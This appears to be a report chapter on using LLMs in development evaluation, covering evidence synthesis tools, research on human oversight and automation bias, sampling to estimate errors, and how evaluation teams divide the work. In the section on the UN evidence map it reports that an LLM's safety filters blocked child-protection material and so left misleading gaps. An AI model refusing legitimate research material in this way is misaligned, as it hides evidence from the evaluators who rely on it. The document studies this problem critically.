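The AI-assisted draft was ready 36 hours sooner, but extra revisions took up nearly nine of those hours. Reviewers found it stilted, and it listed its insights separately, whereas the other draft connected them. The reviewers knew which draft was AI-assisted, and some admitted that AI text made them more suspicious, so their comments may partly reflect that suspicion.

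Claude made more mistakes when the researcher gave it summaries of many papers at once than when it handled one paper at a time. In one case it reported that a study did not cover the UK, when the study did but mentioned this only in a footnote. Someone who relied on that answer would have dropped a relevant study without reading it.

Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, but only four studies, out of 38 in total, appeared in both, and there were some real differences in the findings. Each review listed six ways in which technology affects firms, and four of them supposedly matched. In one pair, the human review found that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that it lowers costs and helps small firms enter a market. Both findings are about costs, but a minister might draw opposite lessons from them.

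Because only one researcher worked on each side, it is unclear how much of this difference came from the AI. Two people without AI might have chosen equally different studies. The AI-assisted list was also more local, with half of its 22 studies focused on the UK, compared with four of the 20 on the other list. Egan and colleagues think human experts should still work out what the findings mean for a particular government, given its political and practical constraints, but they did not test this.

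### Two tools in use

Between April and October 2024, the UN's system-wide evaluation office used an LLM to help map about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 evaluations that UN bodies had published since 2021. Its team also drafted five summaries of 10 to 15 pages on priority topics. People chose the themes and the rules for including reports, then tagged a sample by hand, and the LLM classified the rest. The OECD reports that a core team of three produced the map in eight to ten weeks.

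The team had meant to measure the LLM's accuracy against the hand-tagged sample, but this was difficult because the human coders disagreed despite clear instructions. The sample was still useful for improving the LLM's instructions, because people who knew the sampled reports well could tell when a set of instructions was producing poor results and rewrite it.

The LLM's safety filters also blocked some material, for example on child protection. This is a serious fault in an evidence map, because readers use the map to see where evidence is lacking. An empty cell could mean that nobody has evaluated a subject or that the filters blocked the reports. Passing mentions can have the opposite effect and make evidence look more plentiful than it is. The team found that many evaluations contain some evidence on matters such as funding, but few focus on them. The tools in the Spanish plume test handled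 this distinction badly.

ImpactAI, a World Bank tool that outsiders can now register to use, answers questions about which development programmes work. Wang (2026) describes its five stages in *ImpactAI*. The tool identifies the programme, outcome and place in the question, then searches a curated database of randomised trials. A statistical model, not an LLM, puts the trials' results on a common scale and averages them. An LLM then writes an answer from the retrieved papers alone, and the tool adds a citation for each claim. If the search finds too little, the tool is supposed to report this in its answer.

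This design guards against much of what went wrong in 2023. Wang, who works at the World Bank, lists the qualities the team measures, including recall and the accuracy of the extracted results, but gives no scores. Users judge for themselves whether a study fits their setting, and they can open the paper to check. Including only randomised trials is itself a judgement about what counts as evidence. It makes the averages more trustworthy but leaves out farmers' own accounts of why they stopped attending, unless a trial recorded them.

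### What the rules for evidence reviews require

Evidence reviewers have gone further than programme evaluators in writing rules for AI. According to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, England's medicines adviser NICE called in 2024 for transparency, rigour and human supervision, and the RAISE initiative on responsible AI in evidence synthesis made proposals in November 2025.

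In 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy) and two allied bodies for health and the environment adopted a joint position that supports RAISE. Under this position, reviewers are responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI, with human oversight, if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the work. They must disclose in the published review any AI use that makes or suggests judgements. Developers should publish enough about their tools for reviewers to decide whether to use them. *PARIS* (2026), which presents a set of LLM agents that carry out a review from start to finish, cites the position, so it has reached people who are trying to automate the whole process.

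A more practical version comes from the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research. Grainger and Singsaas, in *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, draw on RAISE and ask teams to record:

- the name and version of each tool;
- the stages in which they used it;
- how people checked its decisions;
- its known limitations.

This information belongs in both the review plan and the final report. Their rule of thumb is to automate repetitive, low-risk tasks and leave to people the decisions that are interpretive, uncertain or central to the review's credibility.

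Evaluators could adopt most of these rules unchanged. The burden of proof is the most useful part, because a team that has to show that AI does no harm must test it before relying on it. But systematic reviewers only have to establish what the studies support. In a Campbell review, they might conclude that farmer training raises yields by 10% on average, and they would not have to decide whether that justifies a second round in two particular districts. The rules therefore offer little help with Scriven's standards and weights.

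### Carrying a finding to another place

Suppose trials of training like the ministry's show an average gain of 10%, and the true effect differs from place to place with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of places will have an effect between −14% and 34%, and yields will fall in about one place in five. Further trials would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce the variation between places. To predict the effect in the hills, a donor has to find out why it varies.

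The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie argue in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) that a programme works only together with other conditions, which they call support factors, so anyone repeating it elsewhere has to check that those factors are present there. One of their cases is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell there, but a project in Bangladesh that used the same approach achieved little. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the husband bought the food and his mother decided who ate it, so the children's mothers couldn't act on what the project had taught them.

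Anthropologists had long written about who controls food in South Asian households, so the planners could have looked this up if they had thought to ask. A current LLM could probably help planners think to ask by listing the assumptions a programme depends on, for example that the person who attends the training makes the decisions at home. A local colleague would still have to say whether the list applies in this district, and might add something that no one has published.

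In the maize evaluation, if secure land tenure explains the gains on the plain, the team has to find out how many hill farmers rent. ImpactAI's records give each study's country, design and population, but a paper may mention tenancy only deep in the text or not at all. Wang lists as future work better support for questions about whether a finding applies elsewhere.

### Missing information or the right to decide

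People therefore have different reasons to be involved in different parts of synthesis.

| Part of synthesis | What may be wrong with the AI's output | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | It omits a limit that the report states | Comparing each claim with the source |
| Combining studies | It lacks some studies and trusts weak ones too much | Access to full texts, and a specialist who knows the field |
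| Carrying a finding elsewhere | It lacks facts about the new place | A visit, or people who live there |
| Choosing criteria, standards and weights | It reflects values that nobody with a mandate chose | A decision by the donor, the ministry or the farmers |
| Applying the chosen weights | It may contain a slip in arithmetic | A spreadsheet |

Better models and more complete files should keep reducing the errors in summaries and combinations, and may already have reduced them more than the published tests suggest. They can't supply a mandate to choose the weights, but new facts can change how much the verdict depends on that choice. If a better survey found that yields in the hills rose by 5% instead of 2%, the programme would meet the 10% standard unless a hill household was given more than twice the weight of a household on the plain. If yields in the hills rose by 12%, the programme would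 meet the standard under any weighting, so the donor and the farmers could agree on the verdict even if they disagreed about the weights.

Before asking anyone to choose a weighting, a team can calculate the verdict under each one that has been seriously proposed. If the verdicts are all the same, the team can report that verdict and explain why the weights made no difference. If they differ, it should publish each verdict with its weighting and name whoever made the final choice.

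## Whether human checking catches AI errors

A contract may require "human review of all AI outputs" without specifying what the reviewer has to do. At least four arrangements satisfy such a clause, and reviewers find different errors under each.

| Arrangement | What people do | What they can find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | Accept or correct each code or paragraph | Invented quotations, codes that plainly don't fit | Passages the LLM left out |
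| Checking a sample | Examine some outputs and infer how good the rest are | Frequent errors | Rare errors, and every error outside the sample |
| Settling disagreements | One person works separately from the LLM, and another decides where they differ | Errors that only one of the two made | Errors that both made |
| Judging first | Record an answer before seeing the LLM's | Omissions as well as wrong codes | Errors the reviewer makes too |

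Under any of these arrangements, reviewers can't tell that an official stood beside the farmer during an interview unless they know something that isn't in the transcript.

Settling only the disagreements between a human and an AI can also make the results look more reliable than they are. Suppose a coder and an LLM each decide whether 1,000 passages mention the cost of fertiliser, and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both misjudge about 10 passages and disagree on about 180, which a colleague can settle. If they find the same passages difficult and share 50 mistakes, they will disagree on only 100. The colleague has less to do and the agreement rate is higher, but 50 errors remain instead of about 10.

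In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues recommend this arrangement for systematic reviews, where two people traditionally extract the same data. An AI tool would replace one of them, and the other would compare the results. Whoever settles the differences shouldn't assume that the person was right. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports that in 78% of disagreements between an AI tool and a first human reader about eye-surgery records, the tool had correctly found complications that the person had overlooked.

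### Why omissions are hard to see

As in the search for research papers, checking an LLM's findings can't reveal what it missed. A reviewer can detect an invented quotation by searching the transcript for it, but she can't search for an omitted passage because she doesn't know what it says.

Omissions can also be the more common error. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians examined 147 AI summaries of patients' records and found 46 omissions and 5 cases of invented information. In another study it cites, of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, the two errors were almost equally common, with 47% of summaries leaving something out and 42% containing invented information.

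A second LLM may not find what the first one left out. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In all seven that none of them caught, the error was that Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

People may not share LLM judges' particular difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. The doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. Evaluators may do worse on omissions when they have to compare a summary with forty transcripts, because that is far more text to check than a short message.

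### Two days for 400 pages

Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists worked together on a definition of effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

- causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it;
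- self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do what the role requires.

Suppose an evaluator has two eight-hour days to review 400 pages of interviews that an LLM has coded. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each page. Reading a 500-word page at 250 words a minute takes two minutes, which leaves her 24 seconds to judge the codes.

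A reviewer has causal power only if the findings will change when she changes the codes. If a colleague has already written the chapter and it goes to the donor the next morning, her corrections may never reach it. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options".

To have epistemic access, the reviewer needs the full transcripts, the definitions of the themes and some knowledge of the districts. Even with these, 24 seconds is too little time to ring an interviewer about a doubtful passage. Her self-control is also uncertain, because few people can read the 390th page as attentively as the tenth.

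A reviewer may want to find errors and still have reasons not to. If she also manages the project and promised the donor that AI would save three weeks, each error she finds delays the project. Requiring her to justify every change in writing could also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that a person who has to report each override may let an output stand when she can't easily explain what is wrong with it.

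By Sterz and colleagues' definition, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. This is another reason why a commissioner who allows too little time for checking should share the responsibility. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the task. A team can only find out by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

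### Does adding a person improve the result?

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

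People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

The first result is a reason to give evaluators AI, but a rule about human oversight adds a person to AI, so the relevant comparison is with AI alone. Here the answer depended on who was better at the task:

| Who did better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
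|---|---|
| People | g = 0.46 |
| AI | g = −0.54 |

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%, better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%, worse than AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This fits the unstated condition of premise 4, that reviewers have to correct more errors than they introduce.

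Choosing a code from a fixed list is fairly similar to the tasks in this meta-analysis. About 85% of the results came from decisions between set options, where humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results for writing and other open-ended work were more favourable, but there were only 34, and chance could explain the gain. The experiments also required performance to be measurable, so they can't show whether a human or an AI is better at deciding how much the farmers' shame should count.

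Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and has similar results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results include AI working alone. People with AI did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

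A team can apply the central finding by having the reviewer and the LLM code the same passages separately, then comparing both sets of codes with a careful reference version. The reviewer can then concentrate on the themes she codes better than the LLM.

### Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. Green found that most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies describe. Green concluded that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

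His examples include police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overruled software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, usually to detain people it had recommended for release. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

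Unlike a judge, who can't check a prediction about the future when she makes her decision, an evaluator can compare a draft with the transcripts before anyone acts on it. Green also uses "human oversight" only to mean a person's judgement when each decision is made, so his evidence is more relevant to approving every output than to checking a sample.

The second flaw can easily arise in evaluation too. A donor who reads that "a human reviewed all AI outputs" may trust a report more, even if the reviewer spent 24 seconds on each page. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. A commissioner could adopt a lighter version by asking what share of errors the reviewers caught in a trial before accepting their review as a safeguard.

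### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment closest to evaluation work. The researchers recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, including 200 excerpts about New Yorkers' experience of Covid and their vaccine decisions. Five workers chose themes for each excerpt from a list, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

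People who worked without suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When others saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. The number of excerpts labelled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, so an evaluator could have reported a rare motive as a fairly common one. People took longer with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident with suggestions.

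Some of the extra labels may have been right, because people often disagreed even without AI and there was no answer key. But a team can't measure an LLM's accuracy against labels that people approved after seeing its suggestions. In the experiment, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

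In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task more like extracting figures from project reports. They asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company tables. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves to control the errors.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
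| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Breaks the rules for which figures count | 31% |

Errors of context in an evaluation are more like breaches of the rules than wrong digits, because the quotation is genuine but the team misuses it. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, although they also changed more correct figures to wrong ones. Offering a bonus to the best 10% did not help. People rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to enter the right ones, so a review form that makes corrections laborious may leave more errors in place.

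These workers had short instructions and took about a minute per table. Professional evaluators know more and have more at stake, which may protect them from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies that showed no such bias, and in all four, experts did tasks from their own work.

Even experts can miss AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories, not text, and the first ten were all correct, which probably encouraged trust.

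Doctors who read biased LLM answers about patients with rare blood diseases often kept their first diagnosis or did worse on a second attempt, according to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. The size of this effect is extremely uncertain. None of these experiments tested programme evaluators, so the rates may not apply to them, but the results give teams a good reason to test their own reviewers.

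### What a sample can show

Sampling lets a reviewer spend longer on each output, but small samples prove less than people tend to expect. If reviewers recognise every error they see:

Chance of finding no errors = (1 − error rate)^(number of random checks)

If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 will find no errors about 30% of the time (0.98^60 = 0.30). Finding no errors in 60 checks is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare. It only makes error rates above about 5% unlikely, because at 5% it would happen less than one time in twenty. When no errors are found, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks.

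Reviewers do not recognise every error. The last column assumes they catch one in three, which was the doctors' best rate with the planted errors.

| Random checks, no errors found | Error rates excluded if reviewers catch every error | If they catch one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 5% | Above 15% |
| 150 | Above 2% | Above 6% |
| 300 | Above 1% | Above 3% |

So it can be better to check 60 outputs against the recordings than to skim 150.

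The number of outputs checked matters much more than the percentage. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) advises checking 10–15% of citations at random and distrusting the text if fewer than 90% are accurate. With 100 citations, that can mean checking only ten. If 20 of the 100 are wrong, a random sample of ten will still contain at most one error, and so pass, more than a third of the time. How much Itad could learn from checking 15% of proposals likewise depends on how many proposals that was.

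In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked an LLM's labels on 198 random segments of investment analysts' reports. A segment counted as correct only if both students found nothing wrong or missing. By this measure, 73% of segments were correct, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The measure is strict, since one missing topic makes a whole segment wrong, but readers can judge whether that accuracy is good enough for their purpose.

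### Sampling by group and by stakes

A random sample can also include too few passages from the people who matter most. If a tenth of the coded passages come from tenant farmers, a random check of 60 passages will include about six of theirs. Even if all six are coded correctly, the error rate for tenant farmers could still be almost 40%. The team therefore needs to check enough passages from each group.

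AI error rates also vary by the kind of information extracted. In the health economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, AI extracted 8.9% of patient characteristics and 25.4% of costs incorrectly. An evaluator who knew only the average error rate of 13% would trust the extracted costs too much.

Another reason to depart from a random sample is that some errors matter more than others. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues argue in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) that average accuracy hides how large a model's errors are. An LLM that reads a yield of 3.2 tonnes as 32 has made one error, the same count as for a misspelt village name. Suppose 30 of 1,000 coded passages support the finding that hill farmers adopted fertiliser. A random sample of 60 will probably include about two of them. If the donor's decision depends on that finding,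 someone should check all 30 and search the hill farmers' transcripts for passages that contradict it.

The team should keep these targeted checks out of its overall error rate, because it did not choose the passages at random.

### What checking costs

AI saves time only if setting it up, checking its output and correcting its errors together take less time than doing the work by hand. Several studies have timed people extracting data from medical papers, which is similar to extracting figures from project reports.

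In 2021, before LLMs were common, reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand and 13.8 minutes to check and correct data extracted by a machine, according to *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*. The saving was larger in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, where extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes a study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand.

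In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers did half of their tasks with AI and half without. AI cut the average time, including checking, from 114 seconds to 83, and accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the average time was 34.5 minutes without an LLM and 27.5 minutes with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

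Cutting the time by about a quarter is worthwhile, but the reduction is much smaller than the LLM's speed suggests. In the ChatGPT study, the extraction alone took 27 seconds, so human work took up most of the remaining time.

Checking an LLM's work is probably quicker for extraction than for coding. An LLM can point to the page where it found a figure, and the reviewer can go straight there. But to find passages that the LLM failed to code, the reviewer has to read the transcript, which is much of the work of coding it. That may be one reason why Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving.

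*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports an assessment of about 7,000 checks that an LLM had made on 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no human intervention, because the LLM was right or its mistake was obvious, but the researchers knew this only after assessing the results. To save time by reviewing only the other 24%, an office needs a reliable way to identify them in advance.

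Teams should time the work instead of asking staff whether AI helped. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, among 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

The evaluator with two days could instead code a random sample of pages by hand, without seeing the LLM's codes. If each page takes six minutes, she could code 120 pages in twelve hours, 60 from each district. She would then have four hours to compare her codes with the LLM's and to read the passages behind the main conclusions. She would leave 280 pages unread, but the team would have an estimated error rate for each district and could correct its percentages statistically.

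### Making checks work better

Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of the evidence comes from badly designed reviews, and that better designs exist.

The most obvious safeguard is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance. People can still abandon a correct answer, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct judgements, so on this measure they would have done slightly better to keep their first answers. A team can reduce this risk by recording both answers and having a colleague settle any differences without knowing which answer is the AI's.

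Showing sources helps when it makes checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easy compared with solving the task alone, but could increase it otherwise. A link to the relevant line in the transcript makes checking easy. A paragraph of the model's reasoning may only give the reviewer more text to trust, and in the blood disease study such reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers.

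Links still don't show what the LLM left out. To make omissions easier to find, a team can have the LLM fill in a table with a row for each interview and a column for each theme, writing "nothing found" where it has no passage. The reviewer can then check those entries against the interviews. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that LLMs were much better at noticing missing text when a placeholder marked the gap. The study didn't test people, but a visible gap probably helps them too.

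Planting known errors measures how good a review is. Before the reviewer starts, a colleague changes ten correct codes to wrong ones and deletes ten others, and keeps a list. Suppose she finds nine of the changed codes but only three of the deleted ones. If she also corrects 18 of the LLM's own wrong codes and adds 6 that it missed, the team can estimate what remains:

| Kind of error | Planted errors caught | LLM errors caught | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
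|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 9 of 10 | 18 | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 | 2 |
| Missing code | 3 of 10 | 6 | 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 | 14 |

Nearly all the wrong codes are gone, but someone needs to go back to the transcripts to find the codes that are missing. The estimates are rough because there were only ten planted errors of each kind. They also assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the LLM's own, so the colleague should copy mistakes the LLM has made elsewhere. Before the analysis, she has to remove any planted errors that remain.

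Evidence is mixed on whether training helps people catch AI errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's errors became better at spotting them. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did, but this may reflect how the academy selects its students rather than how it trains them.

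A general warning that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. In the emissions experiment, people's later accuracy did not depend on whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. The errors they missed were mainly those that required an understanding of the rules to catch. Reviewers would therefore probably gain more from coding a few transcripts by hand and discussing their disagreements with someone who knows the districts than from a warning.

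## How evaluators, data scientists, policy specialists and ethicists can divide the work

Someone who knows the districts can explain why an LLM misread an interview, but probably can't calculate how many other interviews it misread or judge whether a comparison of harvests shows that the training worked. Few people can do all three. The OECD therefore lists collaboration among evaluators, IT staff, AI experts and the users of evidence as the first of three conditions for success, and warns that it needs considerable upfront investment.

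### What each person knows

Evaluators know what evidence a finding needs. They ask what would have happened to yields without the training, and whether the themes are enough to answer the donor's questions. Without an evaluator, a data scientist may build a tool with excellent recall for a theme that isn't relevant to any decision.

Data scientists know how to measure a tool's errors. They draw a large enough sample from each district, and they keep the transcripts used to write a prompt apart from those used to test it. Without a data scientist, a team may accept a reassuring figure without checking what it measures. For example, *Responsibly harnessing the power of Generative AI in UN evaluations* (Segone, 2024) describes a pilot at the evaluation office Segone directed at the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), the agency for reproductive health. A keyword search produced 1,348 evaluation reports,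 AI picked out 253 of them for a synthesis about young people, and human verification put its accuracy at 97%. People then added reports by hand, bringing the final set to 302. If the additions came from the same 1,348 reports, AI had missed at least 49 of the 302, about a sixth, and the 97% figure did not reflect this. If they came from elsewhere, the keyword search had missed them.

Policy specialists know how a programme fits into the rest of government. One might know that the ministry stopped giving out free fertiliser because it lost part of its budget, and that another ministry controls the hill roads. Without her, the team may blame the trainers for the lack of free fertiliser and ask the wrong ministry to fix the roads. But she may have helped design the training, so she shouldn't make the final judgement on whether it worked.

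Ethicists know how to look for harm and for conflicts between duties. An ethicist might ask whether a farmer who agreed to an interview also agreed to have his words sent to a company abroad. Without her, the team may not think of this until after it has sent the transcripts. She still needs someone from the area to tell her which details would identify a person there. Her training also gives her no right to decide what the farmers should value.

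A team also needs local reviewers and the people affected by the programme. A local reviewer could be a teacher from the next valley who speaks the dialect and doesn't depend on the seed list. She can recognise a mistranslation and tell when people are giving praise only out of politeness. The farmers know what the training was like, and they have a claim to help decide what counts as success. A team needs both, because a farmer may be afraid to contradict the trainer and the teacher has no mandate to speak for the farmers.

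*Reflecting on the M&E Universe in the age of AI*, by INTRAC, a British organisation that supports civil society groups, reports concerns that practitioners raised at an event in 2026. They feared losing the personal relationships that help include the most marginalised people, and a shift from participatory methods to ones that only extract information from people. The practitioners chose to attend, so their views may not be representative, but counting coding errors would not reveal the harms they feared.

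### Who proposes, checks, decides and stops

CGIAR's guidance for evaluators includes a scheme by Silva Ferretti, one of its authors, with five questions for anyone who supervises AI:

- Did it do what the team asked?
- Did it do it correctly?
- Was this the right thing to do?
- Whose values determine what is right?
- Whose knowledge counts, and is AI narrowing or widening the view of what changed?

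A data scientist can help with the first question by running the same prompt several times. The second may need a recording and someone who speaks the language, and the third may need an evaluator. No single profession can answer the last two.

The table gives one possible division of the work for the maize evaluation.

| Stage | Who proposes | Who checks | Who decides | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
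| Choosing where to use AI | Team leader, data scientist | Ethicist, local reviewer | Donor and team leader, in the contract | Ethicist |
| Collection | Evaluator | Local reviewer | Team leader | Interviewer; each farmer, for his or her own interview |
| Analysis | LLM | Evaluators who code a sample without seeing its codes | Team leader | Data scientist, if errors exceed an agreed limit |
| Triangulation | Evaluator, policy specialist | Local reviewer | Team leader | Ethicist, if further questions could endanger someone |
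| Synthesis | Evaluator, who calculates the verdict under each weighting | Policy specialist, panel of farmers | Donor, after hearing the panel | Team leader, by refusing to sign |
| Reporting | Evaluator, with an LLM for editing | Interviewers, farmers, ethicist | Team leader | Ethicist, if the text identifies someone |
| Follow-up | Ministry | Evaluator, panel of farmers | Donor | Donor, by withholding the next payment |

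The LLM is used only to make proposals. Nobody checks their own proposal, and nobody should lose a fee for stopping the work. If rejecting flawed AI coding means missing the deadline, the data scientist will be under pressure to accept it. Stopping should therefore mean returning to a method that works without AI, and the budget should include the days this takes.

Three or four people can fill these roles in a small evaluation. The team leader may also be the policy specialist, and the ethicist and local reviewer may each work for only a few days. Checking is the hardest role to combine with another, because people who wrote a prompt or a chapter tend to read it as they meant it.

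### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the donor pays for a mid-sized version of the maize evaluation, with 120 working days and 160 interviews, half in each district. The team leader first works out whether AI coding is worthwhile. An interview fills about 16 pages, and coding a page by hand takes six minutes, so one person would need 256 hours, or 32 days, to code them all. She proposes using speech recognition on the team's own laptops to transcribe the interviews and an LLM to code them.

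The ethicist accepts the transcription but objects to part of the coding. The hill interviews include questions about the trainer who controls the seed list, and a villager could recognise the speaker from the answers even without a name. The donor and the team leader agree that no AI will code those answers. Their contract requires the LLM to find at least 80% of the relevant passages on each main theme in each district, and reserves 15 days for hand coding in case it doesn't.

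Before each interview, the interviewer explains how the team will use software and lets the farmer opt out of this. Three farmers on the plain do so. An evaluator types up and codes their interviews by hand, because leaving them out would exclude the people who trust the process least.

Two evaluators then separately code six transcripts from each district without seeing the LLM's codes, and settle their differences. In the transcripts from the plain, they find 50 passages about farmers who gave up the method, and the LLM finds 45 of them (90%). In those from the hills, they find 40 and the LLM finds 26 (65%). The data scientist stops the LLM coding of the hill interviews.

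The local reviewer reads the 14 missed passages. In nine of them, the translator had rendered a local expression for giving up word for word, as "the field went back to sleep". The team explains the expression in the prompt and tests the new prompt on four new hill transcripts, where the LLM finds 21 of 30 passages (70%). With so few passages, the true share could be between about 50% and a little over 80%. Because of the contract's limit, people code the rest of the hill interviews.

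| Coding task | Hours by people |
|---|---|
| First test: 12 interviews, two evaluators | 38 |
| Second test: 4 interviews, two evaluators | 13 |
| Remaining 70 hill interviews | 112 |
| Three farmers who opted out | 5 |
| Total | 168 |

The team saves about 88 hours, or 11 days, compared with coding everything by hand. If it had held only 40 interviews, with the same tests and results, using AI would have taken about 72 hours, compared with 64 by hand. A team with few interviews may therefore do better to code them by hand and use AI on the ministry's files.

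During triangulation, the policy specialist points out that the free fertiliser ended in the second season, which could explain why some hill farmers gave up the method. The local reviewer advises the team on whom it can safely ask about this. For the synthesis, the evaluator calculates the verdict under several weights for the hill district and presents the results to a panel of farmers. The donor hears the panel's views, chooses a weight and records why. Interviewers and some farmers then read the draft, and the ethicist removes a detail that would have identified the widow who keeps the seed register.

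The published report includes a disclosure, which might read:

> We transcribed interviews with speech recognition on our own computers. A language model (name, version, dates of use) coded 77 of the 80 interviews from the plain. In a test on six of them, it found 45 of the 50 passages in which farmers said they had given up the method. It did worse on interviews from the hills, so people coded all 80 of those. People also transcribed and coded the interviews of three farmers who asked us not to use AI. We did not use AI to code answers about the seed list. The team leader is responsible for the findings, and anyone can ask her until the end of next year to correct them.

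### Arrangements in use

The AI strategy of the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, set out in *The Independent Evaluation Group's Journey of Discovery* (2026), has the most developed rules. Raimondo, Gold and colleagues prepared it as a working group of evaluation, methods and knowledge management staff, and consulted the office's data science community, its team leaders, other World Bank staff and the evaluation offices of other development banks. The acknowledgements name no ethicist and no one affected by a Bank project, although some of the colleagues consulted may have had training in ethics.

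Under the strategy, the data science community shares the governance of AI with an AI Review Board, and new or high-risk uses have to follow specific protocols. The Independent Evaluation Group also wants staff to have safe places to discuss controversial uses and failures with their peers, which makes teams more likely to learn from each other's failed tests. Peer governance puts people who understand the tools in charge of them, but those people may share an interest in the tools' success. Only outsiders can spot what the whole office has overlooked.

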